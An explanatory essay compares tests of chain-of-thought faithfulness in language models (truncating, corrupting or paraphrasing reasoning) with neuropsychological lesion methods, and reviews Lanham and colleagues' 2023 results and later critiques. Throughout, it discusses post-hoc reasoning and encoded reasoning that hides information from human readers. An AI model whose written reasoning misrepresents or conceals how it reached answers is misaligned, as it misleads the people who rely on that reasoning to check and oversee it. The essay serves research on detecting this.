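# Lesion logic and its limits in testing chain-of-thought faithfulness

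## What are these tests, and why compare them with brain lesions?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering a question. Chain-of-thought faithfulness tests are experiments to find out whether this reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer. One way to test this is to damage the reasoning (cut it short, put a mistake in it, reword it) and see whether the answer changes. Neurologists have worked similarly since the nineteenth century, inferring what a part of the brain does from what a patient can no longer do after losing it. They have also argued for decades about when that inference is safe, and many of their arguments are relevant to the language-model tests.

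### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes in all the text so far, produces one more token, adds it to the end and starts over. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means joining the new token onto the end. S(0) is the user's question. The reasoning and the answer come out of the same loop, so by the time the model answers, its own reasoning is part of its input, alongside the question. To say that a model *conditions* on its chain of thought is to say that the probability it gives each possible answer can depend on that text.

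Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while your memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add a single word. You would soon start writing down intermediate results, because nothing else survives the reset. The network is in a similar position: it can do only so much calculation in one round, and the text is all that carries over to the next. (Models do keep a cache of internal values to save time, but the cache holds nothing that the network could not recompute from the text.)

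The example used from here on is an arithmetic problem from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers told a model that 30% of Huhulians, a made-up people, own at least one TV and that 24% of those own at least four, then asked what percent of all Huhulians own at least four. The model wrote four sentences. The first two restated the figures, the third calculated that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and the fourth picked choice D, which was 7.2%. The researchers then asked for the single most likely answer, and the model gave D.

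Those four sentences look like an account of how the model got to D, much like the working a student would hand in. Writing out such working does make models more accurate on many tasks. If the account were also reliable, a doctor, for example, could check the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis before acting on it. But the account may be incomplete or easy to misread, as notes on a whiteboard can be. You might do several sums in your head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that mean something different to a person looking over your shoulder.

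### What faithfulness means

The usual definition of a faithful explanation, one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg wrote before chains of thought were common and meant the definition to cover explanations of all kinds. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found no consensus on how to quantify faithfulness.

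Faithfulness is separate from correctness. If the model had misread 24% as 42%, written that down, multiplied and answered 12.6%, its reasoning would be wrong but could still be a faithful record of what happened. If it had instead seen this question in training and remembered that the answer was D, the multiplication would be right but might have had nothing to do with the choice. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want evaluations of faithfulness to exclude answer keys altogether.

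Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking rationale that played no part in producing it. People still mix up the two ideas, sometimes in their definitions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) borrows the method of dissociation from neuropsychology, as the tests discussed here arguably should, but it counts reasoning as faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. The TV reasoning meets that standard because its sum is valid. To meet Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the model must also have used the sum to reach its answer. The same rate of "unfaithful"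 reasoning may therefore mean quite different things in different studies.

The hardest distinction to keep in mind is between faithfulness and dependence. The damage tests measure dependence, which means that the answer would have been different if the text had been different. Levy and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. To compute 42, the program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 already written out, and changing any of them changes the result. But the list doesn't explain how the program computed 42, because it doesn't include the rule for combining the numbers. They also imagine a version that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. This version works just as well, but a human reader would misunderstand every number except the reported answer.

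Reasoning can also be faithful when the answer does not depend on it. A model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally before writing anything, then write out the same multiplication. This reasoning would be post hoc, meaning that it was written after the answer was settled, but it would still accurately describe how the model reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful and that reasoning that is not post hoc may be unfaithful. They claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if the answer was not settled beforehand.

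### Three ways to damage the text

Lanham and colleagues introduced the tests in the form that most later work follows.

- The **truncation test** cuts the reasoning off, for instance after the sentence about the 24%, and makes the model answer from what remains.
- The **corruption test** replaces a step with a mistaken one, say 20% in place of 24%, lets the model carry on from there and checks whether it still picks D.
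- The **paraphrase test** rewords the reasoning while keeping its meaning, and checks whether the model does worse.

Truncation and corruption test for post-hoc reasoning, so the worrying result is an answer that never changes. Paraphrase tests for encoded reasoning, in which the choice of words carries information that a human reader would not see in their meaning, so the worrying result is a drop in performance. The researchers meant each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to certify a chain of thought as faithful. They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter model from 2023, so their numbers are out of date, but the designs are still in use. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied all three to newer open models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

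### From damage to function

The reasoning behind the tests is that if damaging X changes Y, then X normally contributes to Y. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) gives essentially this as the classical rule for brain lesions. In 1861, for example, Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who could say little except "tan", found damage in the left frontal lobe and proposed that this region served speech. In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's (H.M.'s) hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories, and researchers concluded that the hippocampus helps to form them.

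Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* that brain imaging picks out regions that are involved in a task but not necessarily essential to it, while damage can establish a causal link. Reading a chain of thought next to its answer has the same weakness as imaging. The multiplication would agree with the choice of D whether it led to that choice or merely accompanied it. If the model stops choosing D when someone corrupts the multiplication, we have some reason to call that sentence a *load-bearing step*, one on which the answer causally depends.

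"Contributes" can mean at least two things here. A step is *necessary* if the model would not have given its answer without it. A chain is *sufficient* if supplying it brings the answer about. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adapts both notions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and treats them as probabilities. With the TV example filled in, they come to roughly this:

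- Necessity of a step = P(answer is not D once the step is altered, given that it was D with the original chain)
- Sufficiency of the chain = P(answer is D once the chain is supplied, given that it was not D without it)

To test whether the multiplication is necessary, one takes a run that ended in D, alters that sentence and checks whether the answer changes. To test sufficiency, one must start with a run that went wrong, perhaps one in which the model immediately answered 24%, and supply the four sentences. Neuroscientists likewise inactivate a region to learn whether a behaviour can occur without it and, as *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains, stimulate a region to learn whether activity there can cause the behaviour. The 2025 definitions refer to the *correct* answer, but for testing faithfulness the model's original answer, right or wrong, seems a better reference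 point. The truncation and corruption tests of Lanham and colleagues use the original answer.

A chain can be sufficient even though no single sentence in it is necessary. The first two sentences of the TV reasoning only repeat figures from the question. If they are deleted, the model can still find 30% and 24% in the question, so they will probably seem unnecessary. If the question is hidden as well, they may become indispensable. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* similarly notes that a brain area that a behaviour can do without is dispensable under the conditions of the experiment, but may matter under others. According to Joutsa and colleagues, a lesion of X that impairs Y shows that damage to X is enough to impair Y, but leaves open whether damage elsewhere would do the same. Likewise, spoiling the multiplication may be enough to lose D, but many other edits might have the same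 effect.

### Where the comparison holds

Text edits make far cleaner experiments than the brain lesions neurologists study. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, list the problems with natural lesions. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so they damage some regions often and others rarely, and the damage almost never stops at the border of the area a researcher is studying. Brains also differ from one another before injury. Patients tend to be older and may have other illnesses, and researchers usually see them days, weeks or years after the injury, when the brain may have reorganised.

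None of this applies to changing 24% to 20%. The experimenter picks the exact digit and leaves every other character alone. The control is the same model with the original text, a closer match than any healthy volunteer could be for a stroke patient. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, don't change between runs, so there is no slow recovery to account for. The experiment is also easy to repeat. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought for each problem and cut the collected chains off after each sentence in turn. When a model picks its tokens at random, the same edit can lead to different continuations, but repeated runs can average this out and a deterministic setting can remove it.

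The natural interpretation of a lesion can be wrong even when the lesion is perfectly precise. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording disabled single transistors in a simulated chip and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Some transistors were indispensable for only one game, so it might seem natural to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game.

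### Where it breaks down

A chain of thought is text that the model writes and then reads again, so editing it doesn't damage the model as a lesion damages a brain. In the whiteboard analogy, a stranger alters the board between two intervals, but the person in the room still knows whatever they knew about percentages. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, consider this intact knowledge a basic flaw in tests that only edit text, since the model may reconstruct what the experimenter erased. They say that such tests measure *contextual* faithfulness, how far the answer follows the written reasoning, whereas they want to measure *parametric* faithfulness, how far the written reasoning matches what the network's weights (its parameters) are doing.

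That objection is right about what the edits leave intact, but it can be taken too far. When a problem is too long for one round of computation, the text is the only way to carry information from earlier rounds to later ones, much as working memory does in a person. Damaging the text can therefore matter a great deal if the model needs it, though the model may well not need it to multiply two percentages.

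An edit also gives the model new content, whereas a stroke only removes tissue. The corrupted TV reasoning, for example, includes the claim that the figure is 20%. The model might rely on this claim over the question, or it might detect the mismatch and correct it. Even deleting a step can leave text that looks odd. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a formal argument for interpreting step removal causally, but the argument assumes that the model treats the shortened text as genuine reasoning. If the model detects the gap and compensates for it, the estimate is biased.

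Damage to the network itself is closer to a brain lesion. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models of about a billion parameters and set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one component to zero. They then scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and found that damage to different kinds of component produced different mixtures of symptoms. They treat the results as a stress test, not as a guide to what each component normally does, because a damaged network may enter states that never occurred in training. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) removes sets of attention heads, the units that move information from one place in the text to another. The number of heads removed to reach a given symptom target varied enormously. In one model,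 the lesion for Wernicke's aphasia, which in people leaves speech fluent but comprehension poor, was a single head, while the lesion for Broca's aphasia covered 578 heads, including that one.

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and blank out *activations*, the temporary values a network computes during a run. This resembles cooling a patch of an animal's cortex for a few hours and letting it recover. Cutting a sentence from a chain of thought also changes activations, since the network no longer processes the missing words, but it does so by changing the input without interfering with how the network processes it.

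Tutek and colleagues combine the two approaches. They retrain the model slightly to make it less likely to produce one written step, then ask for the answer with no written reasoning. If the answer changes while the model's other abilities remain intact, they conclude that the step reflected something the network was using. If the answer stays the same, the model may have had another way to reach it, or the retraining may not have removed what it was meant to remove, so they treat their score as a lower bound.

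Text edits and weight changes can give different results for the same chain of thought, but the results are related. When Sun and colleagues trained models to score better on a text-based measure, the score on a weight-based one also rose in 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, training method and dataset. The text-based tests were less consistent with one another. Training a model to do better on one of them improved its score on another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. This is a reason not to assume that truncation, corruption and paraphrase tests all measure the same thing.

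## When does damage reveal normal function?

Cognitive neuropsychologists use brain injuries to test theories of the mind, and many of them care less about where in the brain things happen. To infer anything about a healthy mind from a patient's failures, they must make certain assumptions. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) lists three: the mind is *modular*, damage is *subtractive*, and healthy people share the same basic mental design (*universality*). Much of this goes back to papers that the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza published in the 1980s.

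Cognitive neuropsychologists seldom test these assumptions directly. According to Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017), they mostly defend them by noting that theories based on patients have often been supported by other kinds of evidence. Researchers who edit a chain of thought to learn how a model reasons need similar assumptions, but they have no such long record to support them.

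### Modularity

A modular system consists of somewhat independent components, like the units of a stereo. Fischer-Baum and Campana divide the assumption of modularity into two. Functional modularity means that the mind has separate components. Anatomical modularity means that local damage can impair one component and spare the others. If two functions share the same patch of tissue, a stroke there may well impair both, even if they are distinct in the mind.

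For a chain of thought, functional modularity would mean that the process leading to the answer divides into steps. Anatomical modularity would mean that each step has its own stretch of text. Researchers often edit sentence by sentence, but the steps may not line up with the sentences. In the third sentence of the TV example, the model chose multiplication, worked out the product and turned it into a percentage. If someone deletes that sentence and the model stops answering D, we can't tell which of these steps it needed. The 24% figure has the opposite problem, because it appears in the question, in the second sentence and (as 0.24) in the third, so no single deletion removes it.

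The psychologist Karl Lashley found that some functions in rats are local to one part of the cortex and others are spread across it. In work from 1930 that Davies quotes, rats lost the habit of telling brightnesses apart only after damage to the area striata, the main visual area of the cortex. Destroying the area striata also abolished their maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of the same size. In a complex maze, damage to any part of the cortex caused serious trouble once it exceeded 15% of the whole, while rats in a simpler maze could lose as much as half the cortex with no effect.

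Deleting single sentences from a chain of thought can leave the answer unchanged even when the model depends on the reasoning. In Lashley's rats, the maze habit depended on the cortex but survived a small enough lesion anywhere in it. Similarly, if a chain of thought runs to forty sentences and the model checks its result in several ways, deleting each sentence in turn may never change the answer. The experimenter would have to remove much more of the text, in various places, before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

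A large cut may change the answer just because of its size. Hans-Lukas Teuber, the neuropsychologist who introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955, took Lashley's results to suggest that a lesion might have a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that perhaps depends on its size. In text, one can separate the two by cutting the same amount elsewhere. If the model stops answering D when the multiplication is removed, but still answers D when an equally long restatement of the question is removed, size alone can't explain the change.

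When researchers damage a language model itself, the effect depends on the size and location of the damage. Roll and colleagues ran their main experiments on models of about a billion parameters, but also tested one with seven billion. Damaging a single layer of the larger model produced no detectable symptoms, so they had to damage several layers at once. Removing a quarter of the weights from one part of the feed-forward network, which processes each token position separately, made the model get stuck in repetitive loops in 41% of its responses. The same damage to one part of the attention mechanism caused loops in 2% of responses. If they had tested only single layers, they might have concluded that neither part did much.

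Lashley found that the same lesion could impair performance in the harder of two mazes but not in the easier one. Similarly, if cutting text from a chain of thought changes a model's answer to a hard question but not to an easy one, this may show only that the answer to the hard question is easier to disrupt. Teuber asked for double dissociations because of this problem.

### Subtractivity

Subtractivity is the assumption that damage only takes things away. The psychologist Max Coltheart explained it using cognitive scientists' box-and-arrow diagrams, in which damage can impair or delete boxes and arrows but can't add any. Caramazza called the same assumption *transparency*. Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that brain-imaging studies also rely on modularity and universality, so subtractivity is the only assumption specific to studying damage. If it fails badly enough, the patient has a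 new kind of mind, and studying it can't show how the mind worked before the damage.

Brains reorganise after injury, but Fischer-Baum and Campana reject critics' claim that this refutes lesion logic. If a stroke destroys region X, the function of X may simply disappear while other regions carry on as before. Another region may take over the function, with or without impairing its own work. Or the surviving regions may start to process information in a way that neither they nor X did before. Only this last outcome clearly violates subtractivity, the assumption that damage removes processes without adding new ones. Fischer-Baum and Campana doubt that this outcome is typical, because other methods have so often confirmed what patients seemed to show. A takeover can still mislead a researcher about location. If a stroke on the left pushes reading into an area on the right that normally handles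 faces, the patient becomes worse at recognising faces, and the destroyed area may be mistaken for a face area.

A language model with fixed weights can't reorganise like this between runs, though it may still reach D by redoing the sum from the question. That would be compensation, but Davies notes that a patient's workaround doesn't by itself violate subtractivity, since it may only use existing components in a new way. So at the level of the network, the assumption that damage adds no new components is safer for models than for people.

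The assumption that damage removes components without adding new ones is less safe when the experimenter edits the reasoning text. Writing a false statement into the reasoning adds what Coltheart would call a box, meaning a new component. If the answer then changes, the false statement may have misled the model, and the change may not be due to the loss of the original statement.

Subtractivity also requires the undamaged parts to keep working as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the *locality* assumption and argues that it is "probably not correct in general". She proposes instead that processing in the mind is graded, distributed and interactive. In such a system, each part's behavior depends on the signals it gets from other parts, so removing one part changes how the undamaged parts behave.

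Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of objects such as tools. Under locality, this suggests that the mind has a separate store for living things. In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) built a neural network without such a store. They divided its knowledge only into visual (what a thing looks like) and functional (what it does or is for). Knowledge of living things relies more on visual information, so damage to the visual part of the network impaired that knowledge most.

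Farah and McClelland's network also accounted for a finding that had seemed to conflict with this theory. Some patients have trouble retrieving *functional* knowledge about living things, which should be spared if only visual knowledge is damaged. In the network, most knowledge about an animal is visual, and the few functional facts depend on support from the visual ones. Damage to the visual part therefore impairs retrieval of functional facts too, even though the functional part is intact.

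Farah makes the same case for two other impairments, in disengaging visual attention and in consciously recognising faces. In both cases, she argues, dropping the locality assumption gives a more plausible account of the normal mind. She still thinks researchers can learn about the normal mind from lesions, provided they start from assumptions that allow for interaction.

Chains of thought are far from local, because every token the model writes can depend on all the text before it. Suppose an experimenter changes 24% to 20% in the second sentence of the TV reasoning but leaves the third sentence unchanged. The line 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 now looks like a mistake, so it may affect the model differently even though its text is the same. If the model abandons D, the cause could be the wrong figure or the contradiction between the two sentences. The experimenter could find out by also changing the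 third sentence to match (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06) and comparing the two versions.

### When a second lesion undoes the first

When parts interact, damage can have effects that can't be explained by adding up each part's separate contribution. In the best-known case, in 1966, the neuroscientist James Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex from one side of the brain in cats. The cats stopped turning towards objects on the opposite side of their visual field. Sprague then destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, on the *other* side of the brain, and the cats began turning towards objects on the neglected side again.

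After the midbrain lesion, the cats could orient without that cortex, although the cortical lesion alone would suggest they needed it. The usual explanation is that losing the cortex left the colliculus on that side under too much inhibition from the opposite side, and the midbrain lesion lifted that inhibition. If so, part of the cortex's normal role was to keep the two sides in balance, which nobody could have inferred from removing the cortex alone. Computer models of the brain's orienting system reproduce such paradoxical effects, and the modelers concluded that neither single nor double dissociations reliably show which structure does what.

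Something similar may happen in people. Fischer-Baum and Campana describe patients with aphasia who produced language better when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt active areas in the undamaged hemisphere. Those areas seem to have been interfering with language production. But other patients regained some language ability after a stroke and lost it again when another stroke hit the undamaged hemisphere, so that hemisphere had apparently been helping them.

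A chain of thought might show the same pattern as Sprague's cats. Suppose a model first writes that 24% of all Huhulians own at least four TVs, then writes that the 24% refers only to TV owners, and answers 7.2%. If we delete the correction, the model may well answer 24%. If we also delete the original mistake, it may go back to 7.2%. In that case, the correction was necessary in the original text, and a test of necessity would rightly flag it. But the model needed the correction only because of the mistake, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model can't solve the problem without that sentence.

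To detect interactions between sentences, an experimenter has to delete them in combination. A chain of four sentences has only 15 possible sets of deletions, so all of them can be tested, but a chain of 30 has more than a billion. Because a chain of 30 has only 435 pairs, searching for pairs in which one deletion cancels another is feasible even for fairly long reasoning. That search would miss any effect that needs three or more deletions at once.

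### Universality and averaging

Universality lets psychologists generalise from a few people to everyone. Healthy people may differ in how well a mental component works, but under this assumption they all have it. Davies explains that the assumption also justifies averaging, because if a hundred healthy people share a design, we can learn something about it from their average reaction time.

Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued that the case for averaging scores across normal subjects does not extend to patients. Two people with the same diagnosis may have damage to different components. Averaging their scores makes sense only if their damage is the same in every respect that matters to the theory, and researchers can't assume this in advance. If the damage differs, he wrote, grouping patients gives "meaningless entities". He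 proposed studying patients one at a time. A theory of the normal mind gains support if it can explain each patient as a normal mind with local damage.

Caramazza's universality assumption holds perfectly for a language model in one sense, because every run uses the same weights. But the assumption concerns the design of the system that performs a particular task, and a model may answer two similar-looking questions in different ways. It may recall one answer from training and calculate the other, while writing equally careful reasoning for both.

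Averages over questions then run into Caramazza's objection. A simple way to report a truncation test is to give the share of questions on which the model kept its answer. Suppose that the questions have four choices each, that someone removes all the reasoning, and that the model keeps its answer on 62.5% of them. Perhaps it had settled half of the answers in advance and guesses at random on the others:

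0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

Or the model may have a 62.5% chance of repeating its answer on every question, in which case each answer depends partly on its reasoning. If it instead settles half its answers in advance, its reasoning is post-hoc for those, and the rest depend entirely on its reasoning. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

The damage also varies from question to question. Cutting the TV reasoning halfway removes the multiplication, but in a chain where the model calculates first and then restates the result for several sentences, the same cut may remove nothing important. A same-answer rate pools both cases as if the damage were the same.

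Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) did not accept Caramazza's conclusion. In *The case against the case against group studies*, they called the debate over groups and single cases unprofitable and wanted to ask how researchers can best form useful abstractions. That question is easier to answer for a model than for patients, because experimenters can damage the same model in the same way many times. They can sample several chains of thought for a single question, cut each one at every point, and measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Experimenters can then group the results, for example by whether the cut removed a calculation or a restatement. A plain average is still the right figure for someone who only wants to know how often truncation changes a model's answers on a given test.

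There is some evidence that results carry over between models of about the same size and architecture. Roll and colleagues found very similar mixtures of symptoms across three families of small models, with similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.97, where 1 means identical proportions. The similarity did not extend to humans. When speech and language experts labelled the symptoms in a sample of texts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model texts.

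### A chip that engineers fully understand

We don't understand brains well enough to check whether conclusions drawn from lesions are correct. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* therefore used the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know how it works at every level, and a team had already reconstructed it so exactly that a simulation could track all 3,510 transistors.

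Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and tested the effect on Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removal had no effect for 1,565 of the transistors and stopped all three games for another 1,560. That leaves at most 385 transistors whose removal stopped only one or two of the games, and one would look for a "Donkey Kong transistor" among these.

Donkey Kong doesn't boot without certain transistors, but that doesn't tell us what they do. Such a transistor may belong to an adder, a small circuit that sums binary digits, which one game needs while booting and the others don't. Testing a different set of games could lead us to label the same transistor differently. The 1,565 transistors whose removal caused no harm may still be useful, since the simulation covered only booting, not gameplay.

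Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. For a chain of thought, the nearest equivalent is a set of questions that differ in one respect. Even if the model needs the third TV sentence to answer D, it may not use the sentence as a multiplication. It might copy the 7.2% without regard to the calculation, or treat the sentence as a cue to choose an answer. If the experimenter varies the percentages, the stated product and the answer choices independently, these possibilities start to give different predictions.

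*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same criticism through a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, picks out the few whose problem is specific to video output, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. After similar work on disks and USB ports, she has a map of which parts a computer needs for which functions, but she still can't explain how a computer works.

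### What a lesion can still show

Such a map is still useful. Fellows (2012) notes in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology* that most other methods of relating brain to behaviour provide only correlations.

The recordings from the chip support her view. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A researcher who saw this in a brain might have taken them for brightness detectors, but these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. A statistical analysis of which circuits influence which, done while the chip ran Pitfall, did no better. It missed the known influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other registers. A researcher who gave up lesions because of the Donkey Kong transistor and relied on observation alone would be worse off.

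Language models show a similar gap between what a part contains and whether the system needs it. In the models that Roll and colleagues damaged, lesions more than about 70% of the way through the network had almost no effect on symptoms. Yet comparisons of language models' internal activity with human brain activity tend to find the best match in the middle and late layers. Roll and colleagues think the results probably differ because such comparisons detect the information a layer holds, whereas lesions show what the model needs.

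Davies argues that neuropsychologists look for the best explanation of a pattern of failures, as other scientists do with their data, and never claimed to *deduce* the structure of the mind from lesions. A better explanation may always turn up. On this view, if editing a step changes the model's answer, this supports the claim that the model was using the step, to the extent that rival explanations account for the change less well. The change might instead have occurred because the edit was large, because the text now contradicts itself, or because the model followed the new figure, and each of these explanations needs its own control.

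Even a well-controlled lesion directly shows only how the damaged system behaves. This is why Roll and colleagues call a lesion profile a "controlled stress test" and do not infer normal function from it. They got much the same results when they set the weights to their average values instead of zero, so the findings don't depend on the zeros, but the network was still in a condition that training had never produced. A model that has to answer after half a chain of thought, or after a mistake it would never have made, may be in a similar position. Its answer shows how it responds to that text. To infer what the model was doing in the original run, the experimenter needs some reason to believe that it processes the edited text as it does its own.

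## What does cutting the reasoning short show?

Truncation is the closest of the three tests to a lesion that only removes material, because the model wrote all the reasoning that remains. If a model gives the same answer from half of its reasoning as from all of it, the second half made no difference to that answer. The test alone is not enough evidence that the answer was already settled and the model wrote the rest for show, though researchers often conclude this.

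### How the test works

Lanham and colleagues used a model trained with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra word problems. The model's chains of thought were short by today's standards. They averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

For each of the 100 chains per question, the researchers did the following:

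1. They removed all the reasoning and asked for the single most likely answer.
2. They put back the first sentence and asked again.
3. They went on adding one sentence at a time until the whole chain was back.
4. At each point, they recorded whether the answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain.

The reasoning for the TV problem has four sentences, so asking for an answer before the first sentence and after each one gives five answers. If the model answers B, B, B, D and D, it switches to D once it has the sentence with the multiplication. If it answers D all five times, the written reasoning never changed its answer.

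### Area over the curve

To summarise many chains, one can plot how often the model's answer matches its full-chain answer against the share of the reasoning it was given. The curve always ends at 1, because the full-chain answer matches itself. The *area over the curve* is the space between the curve and the top of the graph. It is 0 if cutting the reasoning never changes the answer, and it grows as answers depend more on later parts of the reasoning.

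Suppose that the model gives its original answer 40% of the time with no reasoning, 50% with a quarter of it, 60% with half, 90% with three quarters and 100% with all of it. Joining these points with straight lines makes four strips, each a quarter of the graph wide. The height of each strip is the average of its two ends:

Area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.95) = 0.675

Area over the curve = 1 − 0.675 = 0.325

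Lanham and colleagues calculated this area separately for chains of each length, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

In practice the score can't get close to 1, because a model that guesses will sometimes match its original answer by luck. With four answer choices and the same five cuts, a model that guessed at random until it had all of the reasoning would match 25% of the time at the first four points. Its area over the curve would be about 0.66, even though its answer depended entirely on the last quarter of the reasoning.

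A steep rise at the end of the curve may reflect copying. The last sentence of the TV reasoning picks choice D, so a model that has this sentence can copy the answer from it. Lanham and colleagues note that their model almost always stated its answer in the final steps. One could check for copying by comparing a cut just before the sentence that states the answer with a cut just before the calculation.

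### The 2023 results

These are the scores that Lanham and colleagues reported for the eight sets of questions, along with the model's accuracy:

| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
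| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. On AQuA, the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two sentences of its reasoning.

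Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between how much the reasoning mattered to the answer, as measured by the score, and how much it improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest score, yet reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, so it must have changed some right answers to wrong ones. The correlation is based on only eight sets of questions, so a single set can change it a lot. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.1 without AQuA.

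The scores follow accuracy *without* reasoning much more closely, with a correlation of about −0.94. This is partly arithmetic. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so its two answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions. On AQuA, the model was wrong so often that its answers could differ on nearly every question. Damage may have no visible effect when the task is easy, as with Lashley's rats in the simpler maze.

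### Larger models depended less on their reasoning

Lanham and colleagues then compared models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they used only the most extreme cut, comparing each model's answer after full reasoning with its answer after none. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other model, including the smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning.

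They found a similar pattern with addition problems, which they made harder or easier by varying how many numbers the model had to add. Models gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often when they were larger and when the sums were easier. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best one available.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested three other families of models and found that 13 billion parameters was not a special size. In the Llama 2 family, dependence on reasoning seemed to fall from 7 billion parameters upwards. In the Pythia family, the turning point came at about 1 billion.

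They also found that some small models kept their answers because they tended to choose a particular letter, such as A, whatever the question was. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks as if it had worked out every answer before reasoning.

To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer choices and asked each model again, without reasoning. They then divided one rate by another:

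Normalised score = (share of answers that stay the same with and without reasoning) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

Three imaginary models answering four-choice questions illustrate the correction. The first always picks A, so both shares are 1 and its score is 1. The second picks at random, so both shares are 0.25 and its score is also 1. The third answers every question correctly. It keeps its answer 100% of the time, but the right answer stays at the same letter in only a quarter of shuffles, so its score is 4. The correction gives the same score to the two models whose answers don't depend on the question, and a higher score to the one that answers correctly.

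After this correction, a linear fit with accuracy explained 74% of the variation in scores, up from 2.5% (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues therefore warned against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness. They argued that if the measure were right, a model would become less faithful just by becoming more accurate.

The 74% figure probably overstates their case. As the third imaginary model shows, the correction itself gives high scores to models that get the answers right, so some correlation with accuracy is built in. But their main objection doesn't depend on that figure, because a model that can answer a question without writing out its reasoning may still write an accurate account of how it reached the answer.

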